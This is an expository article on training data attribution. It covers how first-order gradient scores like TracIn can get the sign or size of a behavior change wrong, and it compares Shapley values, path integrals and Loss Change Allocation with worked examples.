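# Sign errors and additivity failures when attributing behavior change to steps of a training run

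## What it means to divide a behavior change among training steps

Training attribution research traces a model's behavior to events in its training. For example, a language model may be unable to answer a question before training and give a particular answer afterward, perhaps a false or harmful one. Developers trying to repair the model and auditors trying to explain its behavior want to know which stretch of training or which documents account for the change, and by how much. The field grew out of statistics, where, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), people first asked how much a single outlier could change a regression line. The same kind of question is much harder to answer for neural networks.

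A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Large models have billions of them, and θ stands for the whole list. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on a training example z; for a language model it is high when the model gave little probability to the text that actually came next. The gradient ∇ℓ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone grew slightly. Training moves every parameter a little way against its slope, over and over. In the plainest version, stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, the update is

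θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇ℓ(z; θ_t)

where η, the learning rate, sets how far the parameters move. Real runs average the gradients of a whole batch of examples at each step, and most use optimizers that also rescale the result. The sequence θ_0, θ_1, ..., θ_T that one run passes through is its trajectory, and a saved copy of the parameters at some point along it is a checkpoint.

To divide a behavior change among training steps, we need to measure the behavior as a number. We call this number the behavior function, F(θ), and anyone with the model's parameters θ can compute it. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "target function". A yes-or-no measure of whether the model gives the answer works badly, because it stays at "no" for most of the run and then flips. The one update that flips it gets all the credit, even though thousands of earlier updates brought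 the model to that point. The measure's slope is also zero everywhere except at the flip, so gradient methods can't use it.

In place of the behavior itself, researchers measure a quantity F that changes smoothly, most often the log-probability of a given answer. For example, *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of one update on a prediction as the log-probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) after the update minus its log-probability before. For an answer several tokens long, the changes for each token add up to the change for the whole answer. However, the log-probability of one wording can rise a lot while the model still never produces it, and F misses cases where the model expresses the same idea in other words. Any attribution result is therefore about F, and researchers have to check separately that F tracks the behavior.

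With F in hand, the change over the whole run splits exactly into steps:

F(θ_T) − F(θ_0) = Σ_t [F(θ_{t+1}) − F(θ_t)]

If each step's contribution is the change in a measured value across that step, the contributions sum to the total change, because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. This holds for any model and any optimizer. Suppose the log-probability of an answer goes from −4.0 to −3.1, then −3.3, then −1.2, which takes the probability from about 2% to about 30%. The three steps contributed +0.9, −0.2 and +2.1, and the total is 2.8. Negative contributions are ordinary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that gradient descent is noisy enough for the loss on a given example to rise at some steps even while the trend is downward.

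In one sense, then, we can already divide a change among steps exactly, by measuring F at every checkpoint and subtracting consecutive values. Part of the problem is the resources this takes. A run of 100,000 steps and a set of 1,000 test prompts require 100 million evaluations, and we must either choose the prompts before training starts or keep every checkpoint. Measuring at every thousandth checkpoint is still exact, but it gives only the total for each block of a thousand steps.

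The remaining difficulty is dividing a step's change among the examples in its batch. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, began with the case where each step uses a single example. In that case the subtraction already gives each example z a score, which is the sum of the changes in loss at every step that used z, and the scores of all the examples add up to the total change in loss. With a batch of hundreds of examples, the parameters and F change only once per step, and Garima and colleagues saw "no obvious way" to divide that change among the examples. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own sampled attempts at a task (rollouts). *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that step-level scores identified the steps that did the training but not the rollouts that carried the behavior.

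### The first-order score

A cheap way around both problems is to pretend that F is a straight line over the length of one step. The change in F is then slope times distance, and with many parameters this becomes

F(θ_{t+1}) − F(θ_t) ≈ ∇F(θ_t) · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)

The dot means: multiply each parameter's slope by that parameter's movement, then add up the products. This is the first-order score of the step. Substituting the plain update rule gives the score of a single example,

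−η ∇F(θ_t) · ∇ℓ(z; θ_t)

divided by the batch size if the step averaged over a batch. A sum of products comes apart wherever one cares to cut it, by example or by parameter, with nothing left over. It needs no extra measurement of F either, only gradients. If F is the log-probability of an answer, a positive score means that lowering the loss on z also pushed the answer's probability up.

Garima and colleagues turned these products into a practical method called TracIn, and most later work on tracing gradients descends from it. They took the loss on a test example as the quantity to explain and counted a reduction as positive, so that "proponents" have positive scores and "opponents" negative ones. (Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, subtract the other way round, and there a helpful example has a negative score. Anyone comparing the two has to flip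 one of them.) Replaying every step was still too expensive, so the version people actually run, TracInCP, sums over a handful of checkpoints:

Σ_i η_i ∇ℓ(z; θ_i) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ_i)

Here z′ is the test example and θ_i are the parameters at checkpoint i. The formula assumes that training used each example exactly once between checkpoints at a constant learning rate, and it evaluates the gradient at the checkpoint instead of at the step where the model trained on the example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that this shortcut may reduce accuracy.

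The error of the first-order approximation for one step shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so it is small for small steps, but a run has many steps over which errors can add up. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation by comparing each step's first-order score with the measured change in loss, and found a correlation of 0.978 on a small digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. However, they had lowered the learning rate and enlarged the batches to keep the scores from getting too noisy. Correlation also ignores scale. If every score were twice too large, the correlation would be the same, but the sum of the scores would be off by a factor of two. Where F has curvature, meaning that its slope changes over the length of the step, the score can even have the opposite sign from the actual change.

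### Share of the change, or effect of removal

When people say that an example z "contributed" to a behavior, they may mean its share of the observed change or the effect of removing it. The share is the part of the change in the actual run that is attributed to z, here some portion of the 2.8 by which F rose. The effect of removal depends on a run that never took place. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a single step t as the final loss of a run that omits z from the update at step t but keeps the same later batches, minus the final loss of the actual run. A positive result means that the model had a higher final loss without z. A broader version removes z from the training set and retrains.

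A data group's share of a result can differ from the effect of removing that group. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy case with four groups of training data in two pairs. The model succeeds (value 1) if it has at least one group from each pair and fails (value 0) otherwise. By symmetry, each group's share of the success is 1/4, but the effect of removing any one group is 0 because the other group in its pair is enough. Removing both groups in a pair lowers the value from 1 to 0, although their shares add up to only 1/2.

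Garima and colleagues made the same point about duplicates and concluded that removal is the worse counterfactual when a data set contains near copies. That seems right for explaining where a behavior came from. But someone deciding whether to delete a document needs to know the effect of removing it, and "deleting this copy does nothing" is then the correct answer.

A "wrong sign" therefore means different things too. As a share, the score of a whole step has the wrong sign if it is positive and F fell, which we can check by measuring F before and after the step. No such measurement exists for a single example z within a batch. We could apply only z's portion of the update and measure the change in F, or apply everything except z's portion and compare the result with that of the full update, but these two experiments can give different signs. The sign of an example's share can be called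 wrong only relative to a stated rule for dividing the step, such as the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over every order in which the examples could be added.

If a score is read as the effect of removing z, a positive score has the wrong sign when the run without z ends with a higher F. We can determine this by rerunning training without z, but each score we check needs its own rerun. The same score can still be correct as z's share of the change, because z may raise F at its own step but also change the parameters that later updates start from, leaving the final F lower than it would have been without z.

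### Completeness

An attribution is complete when its scores sum exactly to the measured change in F. (Writers on the Shapley value call this property efficiency.) Step totals from measured checkpoints are complete by the identity above. First-order scores generally are not, because each omits the error in its linear approximation. Scores must be complete for percentages to represent shares of the total change. In the three-step example, the steps account for 32%, −7% and 75% of the change, which add up to 100%. If the total change is close to zero, the percentages become very large even for complete scores, so it is better to report the scores in the units of F.

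Completeness is also easy to check, because it takes only two measurements of F. But it guarantees very little, because errors in different steps' scores can cancel. Assigning all 2.8 to the first step and nothing to the others gives the correct sum. Scores of −5, +5 and +2.8 also sum correctly, even though the first two have the wrong sign. A wrong sum therefore proves that there is an error, but a correct sum doesn't show that the change was divided correctly among the steps.

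Kwon and Zou would drop the requirement altogether. According to the survey by Deng and colleagues, they argue that the order of the scores is usually informative enough for choosing training data or finding mislabeled examples, and that exact values add little. This is reasonable for those tasks, but order alone can't tell an auditor whether a set of documents increased or decreased a behavior, and order is what the field's usual test measures.

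### Rank correlation and the linear datamodeling score

The test uses Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each number in two lists by its rank and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses this correlation to define the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The procedure is to draw many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, train a fresh model on each, and record F. Each result is then predicted by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. A method's LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over many test examples. Park and colleagues put the number of retrained models at 100 to 500, which limits the test to fairly small models.

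LDS tests the effect of removing large groups at a time, not whether the shares are correct. With Heidari and colleagues' four groups, the shares are exactly right, but the correlation is undefined. Every pair's shares sum to 1/2, so the prediction is the same for all six pairs, although four succeed and two fail. Summing one score per group also reduced predictive accuracy in actual retraining. On a reasoning task with eight data groups, a kernel model reached a rank correlation of 0.738 when it predicted whole subsets directly, but only 0.386 when it was reduced to one score per group and those scores were summed.

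Noise in training lowers the figure further, because two runs on the same subset end differently depending on random initialization and data order. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show that with R runs per subset, this noise divides the ordinary (Pearson) version of the correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. They estimate λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 data set, so even a perfect method would score about 0.77 there with five runs per subset, and about 0.48 with one. For a BERT language model on a question-answering task, λ is 0.19, and a perfect method would score 0.98 with five runs. Raw LDS values from different settings are therefore hard to compare.

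Rank correlation does not measure whether the signs are right. If the true effects of three examples are −3, −1 and +2 and a method predicts +1, +2 and +5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, but two of the three signs are wrong. LDS also misses sign errors. Since all the subsets have the same size, adding a constant to every example's score shifts every prediction by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. A large enough constant would make every score in the data set positive without changing the LDS.

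As a practical example, Ren and colleagues replace the gradient product with a score that takes less computation because it needs no backward pass through the network. On two controlled benchmarks, the score separated related from unrelated training examples almost perfectly (0.998 and 1.000 on a scale where chance is 0.5). They note in a footnote that relying on the score's sign may first require a brief warm-up.

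## How a first-order score gets the sign wrong: an example worked by hand

A first-order score treats the behavior function F as a straight line over the length of an update, so any error in its sign comes from what the line leaves out. Let δ be the movement of the parameters in one step, g the gradient of F where the step begins, and H the curvature of F there (the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that gives the rate at which g changes as the parameters move). Taylor's theorem splits the change in F into

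ΔF = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher terms

The first term is the score. The second is a single number, and with only one parameter it is ½Hδ². The remainder is everything after the score. The score has the wrong sign exactly when the remainder has the opposite sign and is larger in size. If the score is −3, a remainder of +2 gives a real change of −1, so the score overstates the change but has the right sign. A remainder of +4.5 gives a real change of +1.5, so the score has the wrong sign.

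Halving the step halves the score but quarters the curvature term, so a short enough step always gets the right sign unless the score is zero. How short depends on the direction of the step. A large update can be almost perpendicular to g, and then the score is close to zero while the curvature term may not be. Small scores from large updates therefore have the least trustworthy signs. (This Taylor error is one of three kinds distinguished in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* The others are a mismatch between the assumed and the real optimizer, and system-level error.)

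### Two examples that overshoot together

A first-order score can get the sign wrong even with one parameter. Let F = ½θ² and start at θ = 1, where F is 0.5 and its slope and curvature are both 1. A training step uses two examples, and each moves θ by −1.5. The step takes θ to −2 and raises F by 1.5, to 2.

Each example's first-order score is slope times movement, or 1 × (−1.5) = −1.5. The two scores add up to −3, a predicted fall twice as large as the actual rise. The curvature term, ½ × (−3)² = 4.5, is the whole difference between the predicted and actual changes, because this F has no terms above second order.

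If one example is removed, the parameter stops at −0.5, where F is 0.125. The effect of removal, defined as F with the example minus F without it, is 2 − 0.125 = +1.875, and the positive sign means that the example raised F. The same holds for the other example, and the two effects add up to 3.75. But applying one example's update by itself takes F from 0.5 to 0.125, a change of −0.375. Each example therefore lowers F when applied alone and raises it when the other has already been applied.

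The Shapley value averages each example's contribution over the two possible orders. An example contributes −0.375 if it goes first and +1.875 if it goes second, which averages to +0.75. A path integral applies both updates gradually and keeps recomputing the slope. After a fraction s of the step, the parameter and the slope both equal 1 − 3s. The average slope over the path is −0.5, so each example again gets −0.5 × (−1.5) = +0.75.

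| Rule | Each example | Sum (measured change: +1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order score | −1.5 | −3 |
| Update applied alone | −0.375 | −0.75 |
| Shapley value | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| Path integral, straight line | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| Effect of removal | +1.875 | +3.75 |

Multiplying out the curvature term explains the last four rows. For movements δ₁ and δ₂ it is

½H(δ₁ + δ₂)² = ½Hδ₁² + ½Hδ₂² + Hδ₁δ₂

which here is 1.125 + 1.125 + 2.25. The 2.25 is a joint term that exists only because both examples are present. Applying an update alone leaves it out, and removal charges it in full to each example, so the removal effects count it twice. The Shapley value and the path integral give half of it to each. A batch of 512 examples has 130,816 such pairs and only 512 terms that belong to a single example, though joint terms can have either sign and may largely cancel.

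Removal effects therefore can't be added together. Deleting either example lowers the final F by 1.875, while deleting both lowers it by only 1.5.

### Where Shapley values and path integrals part

The agreement at +0.75 holds for every quadratic F, with any number of parameters and examples. Both rules give example i

g · δᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHδ

where δᵢ is its own movement and δ is the movement of the whole step. Along the straight path the gradient changes at a constant rate, so its average is the gradient at the halfway point, g + ½Hδ. In the Shapley calculation, example i comes after example j in half of all orders and picks up their joint term in those orders only, which again gives it half.

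Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, proved a slightly wider result for crediting a prediction to a model's input features. They treat the Shapley value as an average over n! paths that each change one feature at a time from its old value to its new one. Averaging over these paths gives the same credits as following the single straight line if the function is a sum of one-feature terms and products of two features. We can apply this to a training step by treating the fraction of each example's update that we have applied as a feature.

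The agreement does not hold for a cubic. Let F = θ³, start at 0, and let two examples move θ by 1 and by 2, so that F goes from 0 to 27. The first-order scores are both zero because the slope at 0 is zero. For the Shapley value, the smaller movement contributes 1 if it goes first and 27 − 8 = 19 if it goes second, an average of 10. The larger contributes 8 if it goes first and 27 − 1 = 26 if it goes second, an average of 17. On the straight path, the average slope is 9 for both examples, so they get 9 and 18.

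If x and y are the fractions applied of the smaller and larger movements, F is (x + 2y)³ = x³ + 6x²y + 12xy² + 8y³. The Shapley value splits each mixed term equally, while the path integral splits it in proportion to the exponents, so the smaller movement gets two thirds of 6x²y and one third of 12xy². Both sets of credits sum to 27.

The Shapley values and the path integral can even differ in sign. Subtracting a straight line gives F = θ³ − 9.5θ, which falls by 1.5 over the same two movements. The Shapley values are +0.5 for the smaller movement and −2 for the larger, while the path integral gives −0.5 and −1. Both methods are complete, so each pair sums to −1.5, but they disagree about whether the smaller movement raised F.

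Ward and colleagues wouldn't call either answer wrong. They think Shapley values suit items that are either present or absent, and the straight line suits quantities that vary continuously. When neither description clearly fits, they prefer the straight line because it usually stays closer to the data. In one of their tests, Shapley values gave one feature up to six times as much credit as the other because the paths crossed regions with few training examples, while the straight-line credits stayed fairly stable. Training steps fit both descriptions because an example is either in the batch or not, but we can scale its update to any size.

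The difference between the two rules depends on how close F stays to a quadratic. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested this for the training loss of a language model with 150 million parameters. They saved checkpoints and continued training from each one on a quadratic approximation of the loss at that point. From checkpoints in the first half of training, the quadratic predicted the true fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the training budget. From the checkpoint at 90%, it did so for 8.4% to 10% of the budget, and 10% was the longest stretch they tried. The two rules should therefore be closest for short blocks of steps late in training, at least when F is something like the training loss.

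### A correct score that a later step reverses

A score can also be exactly right for its own step and have the wrong sign for the final model. This time let F be θ, which has no curvature, so first-order scores are exact. θ starts at 1, and an example moves it to 0.8, so the example's score is −0.2.

The next step is ordinary gradient descent on a training loss with curvature h and its minimum at 0. The gradient is hθ, so the step takes θ to θ − ηhθ = (1 − ηh)θ. It therefore multiplies the difference between any two runs by (1 − ηh), which is −0.5 when ηh = 1.5. The run with the example goes from 0.8 to −0.4, and a run without it goes from 1 to −0.5. Training on the example lowered F by 0.2 at first but raised the final F by 0.1.

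The value −0.2 is still correct as a share of the observed change, since F fell by 0.2 at the example's step and by 1.2 at the next, for a total of 1.4. But the effect of removal is +0.1. More steps of the same kind would make it −0.05, then +0.025, so the sign depends on whether an even or odd number of steps remains. This reversal comes from the curvature of the training loss, whereas the earlier overshoot came from the curvature of F. Checking that F is nearly straight over each step therefore does not rule out this kind of reversal.

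With many parameters, each direction of curvature has its own factor, and the sign can flip even though no factor is negative. Suppose an example's update raises F by 0.3 through one direction and lowers it by 0.2 through another, for a score of +0.1. If the next step shrinks the first part to 0.1 of its size but the second to only 0.9, the effect becomes 0.03 − 0.18 = −0.15.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that in small models trained on hierarchical data, the same example can help or harm depending on when in training the model sees it. Researchers have also measured sign reversals in language models.

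### The threshold at ηh = 2

At ηh = 1.5 the step jumped over the minimum, but the training loss still fell. To find out when it rises, apply the Taylor formula to the training loss itself. The step is δ = −ηg, where g is now the gradient of that loss, and in one dimension the change is

−ηg² + ½h(ηg)² = −ηg² (1 − ηh/2)

The first-order score of the step, −ηg², is always negative, but the loss actually falls only when ηh is below 2. At exactly 2, the parameter lands equally far on the other side of the minimum and the loss doesn't change. Above 2, gradient descent raises the loss, so every first-order score has the wrong sign. The same arithmetic applies to the example with F = ½θ². If F is the training loss, each update alone corresponds to ηh = 1.5 and lowers it, but the two together correspond to ηh = 3 and raise it.

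The factor in brackets also shows that the sum can be far off even when every sign is right. At ηh = 1.9, the loss falls by 5% of what the score predicts, so the score is twenty times the actual decrease.

Large models mostly train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the root of a running average of its squared gradients and adds momentum. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, derived a matching threshold. Let D be the diagonal matrix of those divisors. Without momentum the step is −ηD⁻¹g, and the loss changes by exactly

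−η gᵀD⁻¹g (1 − W/2)

W, the active curvature averaged over the step, is the curvature along the update direction, scaled by η and D so that it corresponds to ηh. A step raises the loss if and only if W exceeds 2. This holds without a quadratic approximation because the averaging accounts for the whole remainder, but it requires a twice-differentiable loss, no momentum, and a gradient computed on the full training set.

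Fong and Yang's result for momentum is weaker. If the divisors stay fixed and all curvature is positive, small oscillations die out as long as the largest rescaled curvature is below 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁)), where β₁ sets how much past gradients count. At the usual β₁ = 0.9, this limit is 38/η, compared with 2/η without momentum. The limit concerns whether oscillations grow over many steps, so a single step can still raise the loss even when the curvature is below it.

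They also explain why Adam would stay near its threshold. When W is above the threshold, the gradients grow, which raises the running average, shortens the steps and brings W back down. When W is below it, the gradients shrink, so the running average falls, the steps lengthen and W rises again. They prove versions of this feedback for simple quadratics with momentum and for more general losses without momentum.

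### How close real training runs come

The regime near the threshold is called the edge of stability. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that under full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value (recounted in Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*). The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

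Cai and colleagues looked for the same edge in more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they built a quadratic model of the loss, compensated for its negative curvature, and simulated training on it at a range of learning rates. At many checkpoints, the lowest learning rate at which the simulation diverged was close to the one the run was using. They call the edge "prevalent but not universal". It disappeared when the batch was small enough, and often after the learning rate decayed. If the rate dropped far enough, the edge didn't return during the run.

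They also found slightly negative curvature throughout pretraining. In a direction with negative curvature, the factor 1 − ηh is greater than 1, so in the quadratic model a small difference between two runs grows at every step and keeps its sign.

Meterez and colleagues disagree about small batches. They varied both the batch size and the learning rate in their probes and concluded that most language-model training sits at an edge whatever the batch size. At small and medium sizes, they attribute the instability mainly to gradient noise. This cause matters more for signs than the disagreement does, because noise can make the typical size of a perturbation grow without the step-by-step reversal that a factor near −1 produces. Noise also lowers the safe step size. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt, 2025) gives a sufficient condition for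 the loss to fall on average. Under that condition, the step-size limit is half the usual one when the noise in a batch's gradient is as large as the gradient itself.

In Fong and Yang's runs with GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), how often the gradient reversed depended heavily on the batch size and optimizer settings. They trained the model on 64 text sequences. With all 64 in every step and no momentum, the median active curvature was 2.14 between steps 4,000 and 8,000, and the gradient pointed roughly opposite to the previous one at 93% of steps. If F slopes along that direction, consecutive steps get large scores with alternating signs, and the net change is a small difference between them. Adding momentum of 0.9 lowered the figures to 1.82 and 65%, and also cutting the batch to eight sequences lowered them to 0.18 and 0%. Even on the full batch, momentum combined with a shorter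 memory for squared gradients (β₂ = 0.95, the value Cai and colleagues used) left few reversals, at 19% of steps early on and 2% later. So the gradient probably rarely reverses from one step to the next in ordinary pretraining, even where the learning rate is close to its limit.

In one-parameter gradient descent, ηh determines both whether updates reverse direction (above 1) and whether the loss rises (above 2). This does not hold for every optimizer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied Muon, which replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a nearly orthogonal matrix. They proved that, for Muon without momentum, consecutive updates can agree or oppose each other at the same curvature and learning rate. When they trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, the expected change in loss hovered near zero while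 consecutive updates stayed far from exact opposites.

These thresholds concern the training loss, and an auditor's F is usually something else. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, define a quantity that carries over: the smallest learning rate at which an update computed from one loss raises another. They find it by trying different step lengths along the update, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives. If the first-order score predicts a fall, this is the step length at which its sign becomes wrong. (If the score already predicts a rise, the critical rate is zero and there is no error to find.)

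One experiment computed updates for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, from mixtures of mathematical text and the model's original pretraining data. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the largest tolerable step was only about a tenth as long for the pretraining loss as for the other evaluation losses. A learning rate that gives first-order scores the right sign for one behavior can therefore be far too high for another, even with the same update.

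## Loss Change Allocation: integrating the gradient along the training path

A path integral avoids the error of a first-order score by recomputing the slope as the parameters move. It can divide a step's change among parameters as well as among examples. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *LCA* to score every parameter at every step of a training run, and called the method Loss Change Allocation. Their F is the loss on the whole training set, although each update comes from a small batch.

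Suppose a step moves the parameters by δ in a straight line, so that after a fraction s of the step they are at θ_t + sδ. At that point F is changing at the rate ∇F(θ_t + sδ) · δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the rate of change over the step gives the whole change:

F(θ_{t+1}) − F(θ_t) = ∫₀¹ ∇F(θ_t + sδ) · δ ds = Σᵢ δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂θᵢ(θ_t + sδ) ds

Each term in the last sum is one parameter's movement times its average slope along the step, so a parameter that didn't move gets a score of zero. These scores are complete for the step, and adding them up over all steps gives the change in F over the run. Since F is a loss, a negative score means that the parameter's movement lowered it. Lan and colleagues say such a parameter "helped" and one with a positive score "hurt".

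### Approximating the integral

In practice the average slope has to come from a few points. Lan and colleagues used Simpson's rule, which takes the gradient at the start, middle and end of the step in the proportions 1-4-1:

average gradient ≈ (g_start + 4 g_middle + g_end) / 6

The end of one step is the start of the next, so each step needs only one extra gradient, at the midpoint, which doubles the total number of gradients. The rule is exact if the slope along the step is a polynomial of degree three or less. For F = θ³ and a step from 0 to 3, the slopes are 0, 6.75 and 27. Their weighted average is 9, and multiplying it by the step length of 3 gives the true change, 27.

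The sum of the scores may still differ from the measured change, and the size of the difference indicates whether three points were enough. If the difference was 0.001 or more at any step, Lan and colleagues halved the spacing between points and tried again. They also kept the cumulative error below 1% at the end of training.

They ran the method on four small image classifiers, two trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two on CIFAR-10, and compared it with plain first-order sums. In the table, SGD means stochastic gradient descent with momentum of 0.9 unless otherwise noted.

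| Network and optimizer | First-order fall in loss, as a multiple of the actual fall | Error of the integral | Parameters that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD without momentum | 43.5 | 0.27% | 53.7% |
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 2.7 | 0.001% | 57.8% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 1.8 | 0.004% | 55.8% |
| MNIST, LeNet, SGD | 3.7 | 0.02% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, LeNet, Adam | 6.0 | 0.03% | 51.8% |
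| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, SGD | 12.9 | 0.03% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, Adam | 10.2 | 0.05% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN, SGD | 14.7 | 0.14% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN, Adam | 10.7 | 0.07% | 50.2% |

The first-order sums had the right sign in all nine settings but were far too large. The errors at different steps mostly had the same sign, so they accumulated, because the curvature along the updates tended to be positive. In the one-parameter formula for gradient descent, a 43-fold overestimate would require ηh ≈ 1.95, just below the stability threshold of 2. Batch noise can have the same effect at lower curvature, because random movements have first-order scores that average to zero, but positive curvature makes them raise the loss.

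### Parameters that help and layers that hurt

At a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the parameters with nonzero scores helped. Most of them helped at about half of the steps and hurt at the rest, so there was no lasting group of good parameters. Oscillation is part of the reason. A parameter helps as it moves toward the bottom of a valley in the loss, hurts as momentum carries it up the other side, and then turns back. In the ResNet trained with SGD, the average parameter changed direction every 6.7 steps. Batch noise also contributes. Raising the batch size to 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, increased the share of parameters that helped in that network to 56%.

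Lan and colleagues then added up the scores within each layer over the whole run. In ten runs of the ResNet with SGD, the first and last layers had positive totals, so they hurt overall, while every other layer helped. One might expect training to go better if these layers didn't move, and Lan and colleagues tested this by freezing them at their random initial values:

- Freezing the first layer of the ResNet brought no improvement, because the neighboring layers helped less.
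- Freezing its last layer lowered the final loss on both the training and the test data.
- In AllCNN, where the last layer also hurt under SGD, freezing it made the final loss worse.

All three layers had positive shares, but freezing one had a neutral effect, freezing another helped, and freezing the third hurt. A layer's share of the loss change doesn't predict what would happen if that layer stopped learning.

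Lan and colleagues suspected that the ResNet's last layer hurt because it lagged behind the others as they all oscillated. With momentum of 0.9, an update uses gradient information that is on average nine steps old. As they lowered the last layer's momentum alone, cutting its delay from nine steps to zero, its total went from hurting to helping a lot, almost in proportion to the reduction in delay, and the neighboring layers began to hurt. The shorter movements that lower momentum can cause probably don't explain the layer's improvement, because a tenfold lower learning rate only brought its total to about zero, as freezing it did.

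A two-parameter example shows that lag by itself can produce such scores. Suppose the loss is F = xy, with x = cos t and y = sin t, so that y lags x by a quarter of a cycle. After a full cycle, x, y and F are back at their starting values, but the path integral assigns −π to x and +π to y. With a smaller lag φ, the totals are −π sin φ and +π sin φ. The lagging parameter appears to hurt and the leading one appears to help, and these credits grow with every cycle even though the loss returns to the same value. Lag may partly explain the ResNet's hurting layers, although AllCNN had no such layers when trained with Adam.

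### What depends on the path and the coordinates

The total change in F depends only on the endpoints of the path, but the share credited to each parameter also depends on the route between them. Suppose F = xy and both parameters go from 0 to 1. Moving x first gives all the credit to y, since F stays at zero until y moves. Moving y first gives it all to x, and the straight line gives each of them ½. Ward and colleagues showed that the shares don't depend on the route when all the mixed second derivatives of F are zero, which means that F is a sum of functions of one variable each. A neural network's loss isn't such a sum, because the layers multiply each other's outputs.

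The training run determines the points θ_t on the path, but the path between them is a convention, because the optimizer jumps from θ_t to θ_{t+1} without visiting any parameters in between. A straight segment is the natural choice, though completeness gives no reason to prefer it.

The shares also depend on the coordinates. Changing the units of one parameter doesn't affect them, because doubling its values doubles its movement and halves its slope. Mixing parameters can change them. For any single step, we could choose new axes with one pointing along the update, and that coordinate would receive the entire change in F while every other coordinate received zero. So the finding that barely half of the parameters help applies to individual weights, and the fraction would be different in other coordinates. Re-expressing one parameter on a nonlinear scale, such as its logarithm, also changes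 the shares because it bends the straight line. According to Ward and colleagues, Shapley values stay the same under that kind of re-expression because they use only each variable's old and new values.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) presents a variant of Loss Change Allocation that uses directions of high curvature as coordinates instead of individual weights. The variant scores the loss on single examples and adds a second-order term to the first-order score.

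### The Aumann–Shapley axioms

Economists faced the same ambiguity when they tried to divide the cost of a shared service among its users. They wrote down properties that a fair rule should have, and Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, adapted these axioms to changes in a function. Besides completeness, the main ones are:

- Dummy: a variable that F doesn't depend on gets zero.
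- Additivity: if F is the sum of two functions, each variable's share of F is the sum of its shares of the two.
- Anonymity: relabeling the variables doesn't change their shares.
- Scale invariance: changing a variable's units doesn't change any share.

In cost sharing, any rule that satisfies completeness, dummy and additivity must be a path integral or an average of path integrals. But even all five axioms allow both the straight-line integral, which economists call the Aumann–Shapley method, and the average over all orders, which they call Shapley–Shubik.

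One more axiom singles out the straight line. It requires that if F depends only on the sum of the variables, their shares must be proportional to their sizes. In the earlier example with F = θ³, the straight line met this requirement but the Shapley values didn't.

To single out Shapley–Shubik instead, economists add monotonicity and a technical continuity condition. Monotonicity means that if F never falls as a variable grows, then increasing that variable can't reduce its share. Attribution along the straight line can violate this. For example, suppose F = xy/(x + y) and both variables start at zero. If x and y both grow to 1, x's share is 1/4. If x grows to 3 and y still grows to 1, F ends at 3/4 instead of 1/2, but x's share drops to 3/16.

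For training updates, proportionality seems the more important of the two. If two examples push the parameters in the same direction and one pushes twice as far, it should get twice the credit. Shapley values don't guarantee that. The uniqueness proofs cover costs that never fall as use grows, but a training loss goes up and down. Sun and Sundararajan only "suspect" that the results carry over. Their own uniqueness theorem covers changes in either direction, but only for functions built from one-variable terms and products in which no variable appears twice.

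Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of path from the division of credit along it. They study the input features of image classifiers, but the same mathematics applies to parameters during training. For a fixed smooth path and a sufficiently rich class of functions, the line integral is the only rule that satisfies their axioms. The main axiom requires a coordinate's share to depend only on its own slope times its own movement along the path, which is already close to assuming the result. The theorem therefore supports integrating over each straight training step, but it doesn't establish whether the step should be straight.

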